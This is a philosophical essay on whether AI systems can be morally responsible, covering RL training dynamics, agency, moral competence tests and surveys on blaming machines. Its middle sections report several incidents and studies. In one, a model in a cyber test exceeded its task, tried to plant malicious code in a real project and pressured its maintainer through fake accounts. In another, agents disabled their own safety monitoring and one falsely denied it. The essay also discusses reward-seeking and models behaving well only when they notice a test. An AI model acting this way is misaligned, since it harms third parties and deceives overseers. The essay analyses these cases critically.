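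Pre-training could give a model much moral knowledge. To predict what follows "I'm sorry I missed your birthday, but", a model has to learn which excuses people offer and which they accept. But correctly predicting a bully's next insult reduces the loss as much as correctly predicting a friend's apology, so pre-training teaches the model how both behave without making it prefer either. The model's predictions also don't change the text it learns from. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that prediction fits a fixed, external set of data, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own output. Reinforcement learning is a little closer to how a child finds out what happens when it grabs a toy.

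Preference tuning could turn moral knowledge into steady dispositions, such as refusing to help with fraud. It could also teach a model to tell people what they want to hear, since raters may prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth.

Reinforcement learning on tasks could instil planning and persistence, but it is not particularly likely to instil concern for anyone unless that concern affects the scores. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models using scores that depended on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, in realistic situations from fields including health, science and education. The models also improved on most of more than 50 other benchmarks. This suggests that they learned something more general than a list of approved answers, though a benchmark score does not show why a model behaves well.

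Much more of the training now happens after pre-training. Estimates that Lambert reproduces put pre-training at 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and 7% in late 2026. Over the same period, the share going to reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%. If the case for machine responsibility rests on what models absorb from human writing, it matters whether later training preserves what they absorbed.

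*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation that helps here. If we leave out random noise, each step of reinforcement learning changes the probability *π* of a particular answer by

Δ*π* = *η* × *π* × *f*

where *f* measures how strongly the training favours that answer. Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator equations, to describe how variants spread. The population here consists of the answers the model might give. An answer with almost no chance of appearing therefore gains almost nothing, however good it is, because the training program can score only what the model actually produces. Reinforcement learning thus has selection's limitation at zero, even though it adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

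Unlike with genes, *f* also includes what the model learns from other answers. Rewarding one honest reply can make similar replies more likely, even if the model has never given them.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the term "rich-get-richer" for the advantage that already common behaviour has during reinforcement learning. On this account, earlier training partly determines what reinforcement learning will strengthen, so a model that starts with humane habits is more likely to keep them. A contributor to *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an online discussion, expects this to hold only while reinforcement learning is weak. They think strong reinforcement learning produces whatever strategies earn reward, whether or not these resemble how any human character would behave. Nobody has established how strong reinforcement learning would have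 to be to override the effect of earlier training.

### Which traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that measures the training pressures behind these changes, and tests it on several models and training procedures. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what will earn a high score and doing that.

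Training reinforces a habit of checking dates only on tasks that involve dates, but it can reinforce a habit of asking what the grader wants on every task, because that habit can help with all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in the tasks lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

Alexander Meinke, one of van der Weij's co-authors, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). Reward-hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. His example is a boat in a video game that went round in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of reward. He also describes a reward-seeking model that could cheat on a programming task but does the work properly because it expects a grader to notice cheating, so it behaves as intended for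 the wrong reason.

In the second case, a pharmacy's AI system might refuse to falsify the dates on insulin only because it expects a grader to disapprove. It would be responding to a reason, but not to the danger to patients, and it would change the dates if it expected approval. We would think less of a pharmacist who refused only because she feared an inspector, but we would still hold her responsible. Reward-seeking therefore counts against giving a system moral credit, but does not necessarily exempt it from blame.

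It is uncertain how common reward-seeking is. Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of a model what its grader preferred and what another authority preferred. Versions with more reinforcement learning acted more in line with the grader's preferences. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

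Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet most parents love their children without thinking about their genes. Similarly, a training process that measures only scores could produce a system that cares about patients, provided that caring reliably earned good scores and reward-seeking did not replace it.

### Functions that come from training

Some philosophers think that a history of selection gives living things purposes, which would matter for artificial minds if training could do the same. Millikan and Karen Neander hold that a trait's function is its selected function, the past effect that explains why the trait was kept. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Hearts are therefore for pumping, and a heart that cannot pump is defective even if it still thumps.

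Millikan and Neander use such functions to explain how a brain state can be about something. This theory is called teleosemantics. A frog flicks its tongue at passing flies, and also at small pellets thrown by an experimenter. Millikan thinks the signal that triggers the tongue is about food, because it helped the frog's ancestors when food was there. On her view, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Neander, who wrote mostly about toads, thinks such a signal is about something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system evolved to detect.

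The same disagreement could arise over a language model. If training strengthens an internal state that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, that state might be about danger or about the kind of wording that raters dislike. The two usually occur together during training, so the training history may not determine which one the state is about. Testing the model on dangerous requests without that wording, and on harmless requests with it, would at least show which one the model responds to.

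Gradient descent also has to count as the right sort of history. Justin Garson broadens the usual definition to include traits that outlast their competitors without reproducing, such as the connections between neurons that a growing brain keeps while it loses others. A network's weights do not seem to fit even this broader definition, because gradient descent does not choose between competing weights. When the weight in the example moved from 0.5 to 0.6, no weight of 0.6 had yet done anything useful.

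A defender can answer that later training steps keep the weight close to 1 because moving it away would increase the loss, so the weight's effect does explain why it persists. Whitelam and colleagues' result supports this answer. Their mutation procedure tries changes and keeps the successful ones, and on average it produces practically the same network as gradient descent. If the mutation procedure could create functions but gradient descent could not, two networks with identical weights could differ in whether their parts were for anything, as Davidson and Swampman do on Millikan's view. That position is consistent, but it makes the difference hard to care about.

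The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that preference tuning can give a language model's internal states functions that concern the world, such as producing true statements, and that pre-training alone may do so in limited areas. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, also philosophers, argue that the meaning of an AI system's outputs can depend on facts outside the system, including its history, much as the meaning of a person's words depends on facts outside their head.

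Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning, unlike learning from fixed examples, produces agents, because it trains a system to take account of how its outputs change the situation it faces next. A chess program trained this way gives up a piece now for a better position later. If Butlin is right, a language model might become an agent only in the later stages of its training, when reinforcement learning is used.

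### Whether the functions belong to the trainer

One can reply that all these functions belong to the people who did the training. A hammer is for driving nails only because people made it for that. *Machine Intentions* describes a similar argument that a machine necessarily gets its intentions from its designers' ambitions. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that an agent in its own right must be able to form intentions and that no machine can.

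The comparison with a hammer leaves out how training works. The maker of a hammer decides what the head is for, but nobody at an AI company decides what a particular weight is for, and usually nobody knows. The company chooses the standard, and training finds weights that meet it. Similarly, when a farmer breeds cows for more milk, the farmer's choices explain why the herd gives so much, but an enlarged udder has the function of producing milk whether or not the farmer has ever thought about udders.

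Producing so much milk may be bad for the cow, so a trait can have a function without benefiting the animal that has it. Likewise, part of a network can have the function of detecting danger although nothing good or bad ever happens to the network. Selected functions could help explain how a machine's states are about things and how it can make mistakes, but they do not give it interests or show that it values anything.

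A machine might develop goals of its own if it set the standard for its own training. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a test of this idea on a small language model. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the answers it had scored highly. The model developed somewhat differently in each of 60 runs. Some versions claimed to have human feelings, one began stating that its answer deserved full marks, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense.

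Zhong calls this a toy project, and the model was far smaller than the ones people normally use. Still, nobody would say that the hyphenated nonsense showed more of the model's own values than its earlier replies did. The mercenary who became a peace activist at least had some sympathy for his victims, but letting a system choose its own scores is of little use if it has nothing to base the choice on.

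### Learning from what people have written

Language models do have a large record of human values to draw on, since people have written about promises, cruelty and forgiveness for thousands of years. Learning from this record is the third route to duplication, and children also take it to some extent. No child works out from scratch why promises matter, and much of what adults tell children comes from arguments other people settled long ago.

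A model that can explain whether an unfamiliar excuse is a good one has learned something about excuses themselves, rather than only copying what people write about them. Suppose one person missed a friend's wedding because they had stopped to help a stranger who was choking, and another missed it to finish a jigsaw puzzle. A model that had only memorised sentences could not explain why only the first person has a good excuse, or how the answer would change if an ambulance had already arrived. Hills's test of moral understanding requires this kind of ability, and it applies equally to what a child has learned from stories.

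Chai and Railton point out that language models learn language in a fundamentally different way from people. When a toddler hits his brother, a parent whose displeasure he minds tells him not to, while his brother is still crying. In pre-training, the same lesson is just more text for the model to predict. The parent also addresses the child as someone who could have acted differently and will do better, whereas nobody who wrote a web page was addressing the model.

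The later stages narrow this difference somewhat, since the model then acts and the consequences change it. But the rater who marks a reply as worse is not usually the person the reply would have hurt, and the score doesn't include a reason. If Vargas and McGeer are right that blame helps to create responsible agents, preference tuning is a poor imitation of blame. A user who explains to a model why its answer was cruel acts more like a parent, although the explanation does not normally change the model's weights during the conversation.

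How much this matters depends on what the child's circumstances contribute. Patients who lack the usual guilt or sympathy seem to acquire moral knowledge more easily than the motivation to act on it. A model could therefore get much of what answerability requires from text. Training can certainly make the model act as though it minds a parent's displeasure, but whether anything in it corresponds to minding could remain an open question.

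### Desires made of simpler desires

Daniel Dennett defended a broadly computational view of the mind for most of his career, but late in life he came to doubt that the usual kind of computation was enough. *Questioning computationalism* traces this change to his review of *Incomplete Nature*, a book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. In 2017, Dennett suggested that a real mind must be made of parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring and agency.

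*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that develops this suggestion, explains how Deacon thinks such caring could begin. Two physical processes that would each soon run down alone can interfere with each other in a way that keeps both going. More elaborate purposes can then develop from such pairs, and at every level the parts do work to maintain the whole, whereas a rock lasts only because it passively resists change.

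The talk compares a company, which still aims at profit after replacing an employee, with a volunteer club, whose goals shift as members come and go because they consist of what the members want. The club's goals are also harder to fake. Someone could meet the company's profit goal by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to fool the club they would have to fool each member. The boat that circled for points also had a goal that was easy to fake. On this view, the game-playing program AlphaGo does not really care about winning, and language models may be no different, however much they know.

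If this is right, current language models lack something that matters to attributability, because an act can express an agent's values only if the agent has values. Yet the contrast is less clear than the talk suggests. Real companies often change direction when they hire different people, and a language model's training rewards many different things, so its aims may be less centralised than AlphaGo's. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results also suggest that changing a model's behaviour in one area can affect its behaviour in many others, which is a modest sign of integration. But a network clearly lacks parts that maintain themselves, since its weights stay the same on a disk without doing anything.

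A desire also may not have to be made of smaller desires. Water is wet although no single molecule is, and a neuron's activity might contribute to a person's love for a child without the neuron wanting anything. Dennett and Deacon describe how caring probably developed in living things, but their account does not show that it could develop only that way.

*Desire homuncularism* defines the requirement by what the parts do, and finds nothing in principle to prevent a non-living system from meeting it. Yoshida's simulated agents have goals about as simple as a thermostat's. A soft robot would come closer to meeting the requirement if each of its parts detected and repaired its own damage, and if the robot's aims changed as those parts did. Engineers would then have to combine this with what a language model learns from people, because maintaining its own body would not alone give the robot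 a reason to keep a promise.

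## What trained AI systems do when moral reasons matter

The second route to duplication would be to build the capacities for responsibility directly, without repeating the history that gave them to people. AI companies mostly have other aims, but their agents already make plans, use tools and discuss right and wrong, so we can ask which of these capacities the agents have. A responsible agent has to recognise moral reasons, act on them, and own what it does, which means treating its acts as its own and being able to answer for them. Present systems are good at recognising moral reasons, at least when asked. The evidence that they reliably act on those reasons is much weaker, and it is unclear whether they own anything they do.

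### Free will and agency

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for free will: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. To test for them, he asks whether treating a system as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than describing its mechanism does. A thermostat fails because a mechanical explanation of how it turns on the heating is simple and complete. List thinks a basic chess computer fails too. A modern AI agent might pass. If it checks the price of a flight twice before buying a ticket, we can usefully explain this by saying that it wanted a cheap flight and thought the price might drop, but not by listing billions of multiplications.

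The computer running the agent may be deterministic, meaning that its exact state fixes what it does next, but List argues that the agent still has alternatives at the level where we describe its beliefs and goals. Many exact states fit the description "wants a cheap flight and thinks the price might drop", and some lead to buying now while others lead to waiting. A critic can object that these alternatives exist only because the description leaves out detail, and that blame requires a stronger ability to do otherwise. The same objection applies to people, however, if human brains are deterministic.

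An agent has causal control over an action when it would not have acted without its intention, and with the same intention would also have acted in similar circumstances. Researchers can check this more easily in machines than in people, because they can run the same model many times and change one fact at a time.

Chai and Railton describe agency along seven dimensions: representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning, learning, expecting results, making decisions, and doing all this without outside control. An agent that books travel has each of these to some degree, but so could an agent that commits fraud. Like List's conditions, the seven dimensions leave out the moral cognition that responsibility also needs.

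Chai and Railton treat regulating oneself by norms as a further capacity. They warn that natural selection gave people dispositions to cooperate and to avoid harming others, which AI agents do not inherit. This supports part of premise 3 of the origin argument, but they do not conclude that machines could never acquire these dispositions. They compare instilling them to bringing up children, who start resisting adults' requests they see as harmful or unfair at the age of three or four. An agent that only obeyed would be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user.

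### Whether sampling rules out choice

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that present language models cannot be responsible because they cannot commit themselves to anything. Keshet holds that commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker, and the capacity to take an action as one's own. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" when there is no dog has made a mistake, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

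At each step in producing text, a model calculates a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. A sampling procedure then picks one, often at random, with more likely tokens having a better chance. Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice and does not make the model the author of the result. This fits the case of Paru, who did not seem any more responsible for the killing she committed because it was undetermined.

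Sampling words at random does not mean that a model makes no choice. Suppose a pharmacy manager asks the system to change the dates on the insulin, and the model gives a probability of 0.97 to "No" as the first word of its reply and 0.03 to "Sure". The random draw determines which word appears, but it does not explain why "No" was so much more likely. Now suppose the probabilities reverse when the manager adds that the printed date was a clerical error, but stay the same when the manager merely sounds more impatient. The system's answer then depends on the morally relevant fact, so outwardly it behaves as if it is responding to a reason. Engineers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token.

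Keshet answers that statistical correlations govern the models' behaviour, rather than control that responds to reasons. But describing how a system learned does not rule out that it responds to reasons, because it might have learned to do so by picking up statistical patterns. We could describe a child's moral development in the same way, as brain cells adjusting their connections. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training, which overlooks the reinforcement learning that developers now use, where a model learns from answers it has sampled itself.

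Keshet's point about commitment is stronger. Someone who makes a promise can later see that they broke it. According to Keshet, a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, but their friends remember what they said and can hold them to it. Many language models start each conversation without a record of earlier ones. If Claude had promised Baude to make a backup next time, the promise would have had no effect unless someone had stored it where Claude would read it before the next job.

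An agent that recorded its promises, consulted the record and changed its plans to keep them would come closer to making commitments. Engineers could add such a record to a language model without changing how it samples words. Keshet would still deny that the promises meant anything to the agent. That objection depends on whether a machine's states can be about anything in their own right. Coelho Mollo and Millière think they can, as a result of training.

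### Recognising moral considerations

Tests of moral reasoning often check only whether a model's answer is acceptable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (producing acceptable answers) and moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). A model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

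*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) finds three faults in earlier tests. The scenarios point out which features matter morally, the scoring focuses on verdicts rather than reasoning, and few tests check whether a model notices that it needs more information. The paper's method assesses whether a model can identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgment and recognise what it does not know. In such a test, the pharmacy's system might receive a long stock list with the expired insulin somewhere in the middle. It would have to notice the danger without a hint and ask whether the printed date could be an error.

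*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that some recent research exaggerates how badly models reason about morality. Researchers often score a model's analysis against a rubric, a list of considerations a good answer should mention. When leading models wrote such rubrics themselves, they included 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human-written ones. Models also got no credit under the human rubrics for some reasonable points they had made.

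This is good evidence that models can recognise moral reasons when asked for them, but it doesn't show much about whether they would notice the same reasons in the middle of a job or act on them. A model can list the objections to falsifying a date without having to give anything up.

All these comparisons use human answers as the standard, which would be unhelpful for a machine with values unlike ours, such as an artificial version of Darwin's bee. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes looking instead for structural conditions of moral competence before deciding which values a model should have.

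### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

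AISI had deliberately given the model access to the internet, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally available models were off. These conditions explain how the model could act as it did, but not why it did so.

The model may have had an excuse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers were unsure about when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An actor who fires a gun that he reasonably believes is a prop is not a murderer, even if someone has loaded it. Likewise, a model that reasonably believed it was deceiving an imaginary person would have done much less wrong than one that knew the person was real.

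*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 showed these problems most clearly, but models from other companies gave similar results.

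The model's answers to direct questions suggest that it could recognise the moral reason against attacking, but its attacks show that this reason often failed to guide its actions. If it sincerely believed while working that its targets were imaginary, it had no good grounds for that belief. It may also have been looking for an excuse to do what it was going to do anyway.

The belief that the situation was simulated happened to be true in the replays. But the original target was a real person, and the model's reasoning about that person had the same fault. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as simulated.

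The investigation was about alignment, which UK AISI defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. A failure of alignment is not always a moral failure, since a model that faithfully carried out a criminal's wishes would be aligned with the criminal. In this incident, it may also have been a moral failure, because the model deceived a real person for a test score or a completed task.

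### The comparison with weakness of will

People also act against their own better judgment. A smoker may sincerely believe that she should not smoke around her baby and light a cigarette anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and it does not usually exempt anyone from blame. Fischer and Ravizza allow for it by requiring that a responsible agent recognise reasons in a fairly regular pattern, but only that it would act on a sufficient reason in at least some circumstances.

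By this standard, Mythos 5 could attack despite knowing better and still have the capacity for responsibility, just as a person who lies can. The other 34 runs do not show that it has this capacity, because it may never have considered attacking anyone in them. Better evidence would be a run in which it was about to attack but stopped because it noticed that a real person would suffer.

The comparison is also imperfect because the smoker has her belief and her craving at the same time, and usually feels some conflict between them. When a model gives its opinion in one run and attacks in another, the two runs share only the model's weights. The model is more like someone who says in a survey that lying is wrong, then lies at work the next week without thinking of the survey. That person's mistake might be a failure to apply what they know rather than a failure of will. To show weakness of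 will in the strict sense, the model would have to judge the attack harmful and carry on with it in the same run.

The model's bad justifications also resemble those of an embezzler who tells himself that he is only borrowing the money. We do not excuse him just because he half believes it. He tells himself this because he wants the money and would feel guilty without the story. It is uncertain whether a model has any similar motive for reasoning badly. People with psychopathy, who usually know moral rules but often break them, offer a comparison that does not involve guilt.

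### Good conduct for the grader's sake

Newer models behaved better in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' realising that they were being tested. A model that refrains because it has noticed a test is responding to the prospect of disapproval, and might attack the same person if it thought nobody was looking.

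If the model is responding to disapproval, so were the five-year-olds who took another child's sticker much less often when someone was watching. Most of those children presumably grew up to be responsible adults. But adults expect a responsible person to have other reasons too, and a test the model can recognise cannot show whether it has them.

Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate these reasons in their experiment with invented documents, which Højmark and colleagues published in July 2026 as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Versions of a model with more reinforcement learning sided more with their grader. The versions came from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model. That run included no safety training, so the result may not apply to models that companies release.

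The experiment bears on which reasons a model acts on, but it also supports the view that some models meet List's condition of causal control, which an agent can meet even when it acts for a poor reason. When Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader, the models' behavior changed accordingly.

### Owning the act

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to interfere with its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied the interference, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

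The denial is relevant to whether the agent regards the act as its own. If the agent lied to avoid blame, it must have understood that people would hold the act against it. A child who hides the pieces of a broken vase understands this too, and parents take the hiding as a sign that the child is old enough to know better. But the agent may also have had no accurate record of what it had done, or may have produced a denial because accused people often write one, and a confession would be open to the same doubts.

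*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes research in which Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and checked whether this affected what the models reported about themselves. The models showed some awareness of their own states, but it was limited and highly unreliable. A model's explanation of its conduct is therefore not reliable enough to accept without checking it against other evidence, such as a log of its actions.

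Fenoglio argues that such experiments could never show that a model holds commitments, however well it performed. Holding a commitment means having a position in a social practice in which others can challenge what you do, impose sanctions and withdraw their trust, and you have to bear the consequences. Two signatures on a contract may look identical even though only one signer had the authority to sign, and studying the handwriting would not reveal which. Similarly, the words of Claude's apology to Baude could not establish that Claude was in a position to apologise.

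This argument avoids the main objections to Keshet because it does not depend on how a model produces its words. But it makes responsibility depend heavily on whom a community admits to the practice, and communities have often excluded people who were fully capable of taking part. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung suggests a standard that depends more on the agent itself. An agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs, can think about its reasons as reasons, and can endorse or revise them as a result. Dung assumes that none of this requires consciousness, but admits that this is controversial. Mythos 5 fell short of the standard when it relied on invalid justifications for thinking that its targets were simulated. A model would come much closer to acting on its own reasons if it examined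 such a justification, saw that it was invalid and called off the attack.

An apology afterwards would be weaker evidence than calling off the attack. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare perceiving a mind behind fluent language to seeing a face in a cloud. Apologies are especially likely to give this impression, because the models learned to write them from people, many of whom were sorry. We would have better evidence that an agent owned its mistake if it reported the mistake before anyone asked, gave an account that matched the log, repaired the damage and stopped making the same error.

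A long record of such conduct would be good evidence of answerability, but it would not establish that the agent felt anything or deserved to suffer for what it had done. If Semler is right, both a robot without consciousness and a machine that felt remorse could behave in all these ways.

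## What surveys show about blaming machines

Researchers can ask people whether they would hold a remorseful machine responsible but not a robot without consciousness that behaved in exactly the same way, because a questionnaire can stipulate what a machine feels or who made it. Most of these surveys use vignettes, short invented stories in which one detail varies between groups of respondents. The answers give some idea of whether the ordinary concept of responsibility is tied to feeling, to a body or to a history.

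### Feeling and planning

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) is based on 2,399 online questionnaires about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents compared the characters in pairs on a single question, such as which was better able to feel pain. In their answers, mental capacities fell into two groups: "experience", which includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and "agency", which includes self-control, planning, memory and thought. Respondents credited God with a lot of agency but little experience.

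In one question, respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the characters, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency but only 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. These results count against the idea that ordinary people share the organic view, on which only beings that feel are proper objects of moral appraisal. But morality is one of the capacities that make up agency, so part of the correlation between agency and punishment is built in. Also, only one of the 13 characters was a machine.

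Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, tested the role of feeling more directly. In their first study, 324 students read about people or about robots that looked just like people. One robot yelled when a car door slammed on its hand, another apologised for spilling water, and a third freed a dog's trapped paw. Although the robots behaved the same way as the people, students rated them much lower on moral responsibility, by about one and a quarter standard deviations.

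In the second study, some of the 278 students were told that the robots really felt pain and emotions, and the rest were told that the robots only appeared to. The first group rated the robots' free will slightly higher, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was on the edge of statistical significance. The groups' ratings of moral responsibility did not reliably differ. Belief in the robots' emotions accounted for the difference in free will ratings, but belief that they could experience sounds or smells did not.

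Nahmias and colleagues, like Véliz, think that a being without feelings cannot care about anything, and they conclude that it would lack free will. The students' ratings of free will give this view some support, but their ratings of responsibility do not. However, many students may not have believed the description of the robots. Those who read that the robots were conscious rated the robots' capacity for sensation only about 0.9 of a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than those who read that the robots were not conscious.

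An earlier study by Joshua Shepherd, which Nahmias and colleagues describe, found a clearer link. In Shepherd's story, a humanoid robot called Sal finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. People tended to hold Sal morally responsible if they read that the robots were conscious, and tended not to if they read that the robots weren't. But only the conscious robots deliberated consciously about what to do, so respondents may have been reacting to the difference in deliberation rather than in feeling.

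### Guilty minds without living bodies

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

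With the effects of the other factors set aside, Jarvis's knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for only about 4%. Respondents thought the act equally wrong whether a person, a company or a robot had done it. They also blamed the company, which has no body of its own, about as much as the employee.

The shape of a machine's body may affect blame more than whether it is alive. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which a person, a humanoid robot, a robot with wheels and arms, or a computer in a box had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Respondents blamed the humanoid robot about as much as the person. They blamed the less human-looking machines more than the person for not making the sacrifice.

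Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Respondents agreed about as readily for the robot as for the employee, and did not switch to a more cautious wording, such as that the robot "had information". Stuart and Kneer conclude that people sincerely attribute guilty minds to machines. But the story had already stated, "Jarvis knows this," so respondents who thought that a robot cannot really know things would have had to contradict the story to say so.

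Unexpectedly, respondents blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people want to keep looking for a human culprit. Their experiment could not confirm this because it asked only about Jarvis.

### A robot pilot and its general

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, did ask about a human superior. They gave 307 people in three countries an adapted version of Sparrow's story about an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In their version, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

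| Country | Respondents | Robot pilot less responsible than human pilot by | General more responsible when the pilot was a robot by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Respondents assigned the pilot and general together about the same average responsibility in both versions. They seem to have shifted some responsibility from the robot to the general, which fits the idea that people look for a human to blame.

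Respondents still assigned the robot a good deal of moral responsibility. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. This differs from Sparrow's claim that we "typically baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible. The respondents were probably not just confusing moral with causal responsibility, because they rated the robot's causal responsibility separately. The averages may hide disagreement, however. Stuart and Kneer report that about 60% to 70% of participants in Malle's experiments were comfortable blaming artificial agents, so a large minority apparently did react as Sparrow described.

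### Expecting reasons from a machine

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight senses of responsibility separately, because a single rating does not show which sense respondents had in mind. Their respondents, all in the United States, read about bail decisions based on real cases from Florida. Two hundred read cases in which a human or an AI program advised a judge, and another 194 read cases in which a human judge or the program made the decision.

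Lima and colleagues measured answerability by asking whether the adviser or decision-maker should justify what it did. Answerability received the highest ratings for both humans and AI. Respondents expected slightly less justification from an AI adviser than from a human one (0.17 points lower on a seven-point scale), but about as much from an AI decision-maker as from a human judge. They rated humans higher on having the authority, skills and duty to do the job. Ratings of blame and liability (the duty to compensate victims) were similar for humans and AI.

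The human and the machine received similar ratings of blame, but both ratings were low. A judge who releases a defendant on reasonable grounds has not obviously done wrong, even if the defendant later commits a crime. The result may only show that people assign little blame to a machine in cases where they would also assign little to a human.

The ratings of answerability are also ambiguous. Respondents may have wanted the bail program to be open to inspection without expecting it to defend its decisions as an agent would. Someone refused a loan, for example, may demand to know how the bank's formula works without thinking the formula had reasons for the refusal.

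### Blame without punishment

A person could blame the robot pilot and still think that imprisoning it would be pointless. Stuart and Kneer describe several philosophical accounts of blame that help explain why. On some accounts, blame is a judgment that someone has behaved badly, which a person can make without any strong feeling. On others, it involves resentment or indignation, or is meant to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. Someone who gives the robot a high blame rating on a questionnaire may be blaming it only in the first sense.

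Punishment usually has further aims, such as deterring or reforming offenders, or making them suffer as they deserve. Prison could achieve none of these aims with a robot that did not mind being there.

Gray and colleagues' finding that deserving punishment is linked to agency is compatible with this, because someone can deserve a punishment that would achieve nothing. A war criminal with only a week to live may still deserve twenty years in prison. The surveys described here included no question about whether punishing a machine would achieve anything, so they cannot confirm that respondents reason this way.

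The legal philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for a robot's act but nobody deserves it. He fears that people will then find scapegoats. Kraaijeveld (2019) replies in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the desire for retribution cannot justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame, and that people should take responsibility for what they do with this desire.

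### Makers and manipulators

Surveys about feelings and bodies leave out the part of the origin argument that concerns history. Nahmias and colleagues tested one historical difference by telling some students that the robots had learned from experience and others that engineers had programmed the robots with everything they needed. This made no reliable difference to any rating in either study. The students may still have thought of all robots as programmed, whatever they were told.

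Nahmias and colleagues also mention work with stories about aliens. Most people seem to assume that aliens are conscious and have free will. Aliens would share no ancestors with us, so these people apparently do not think free will requires human descent. They may still think it requires life, since they did not assume the same about robots.

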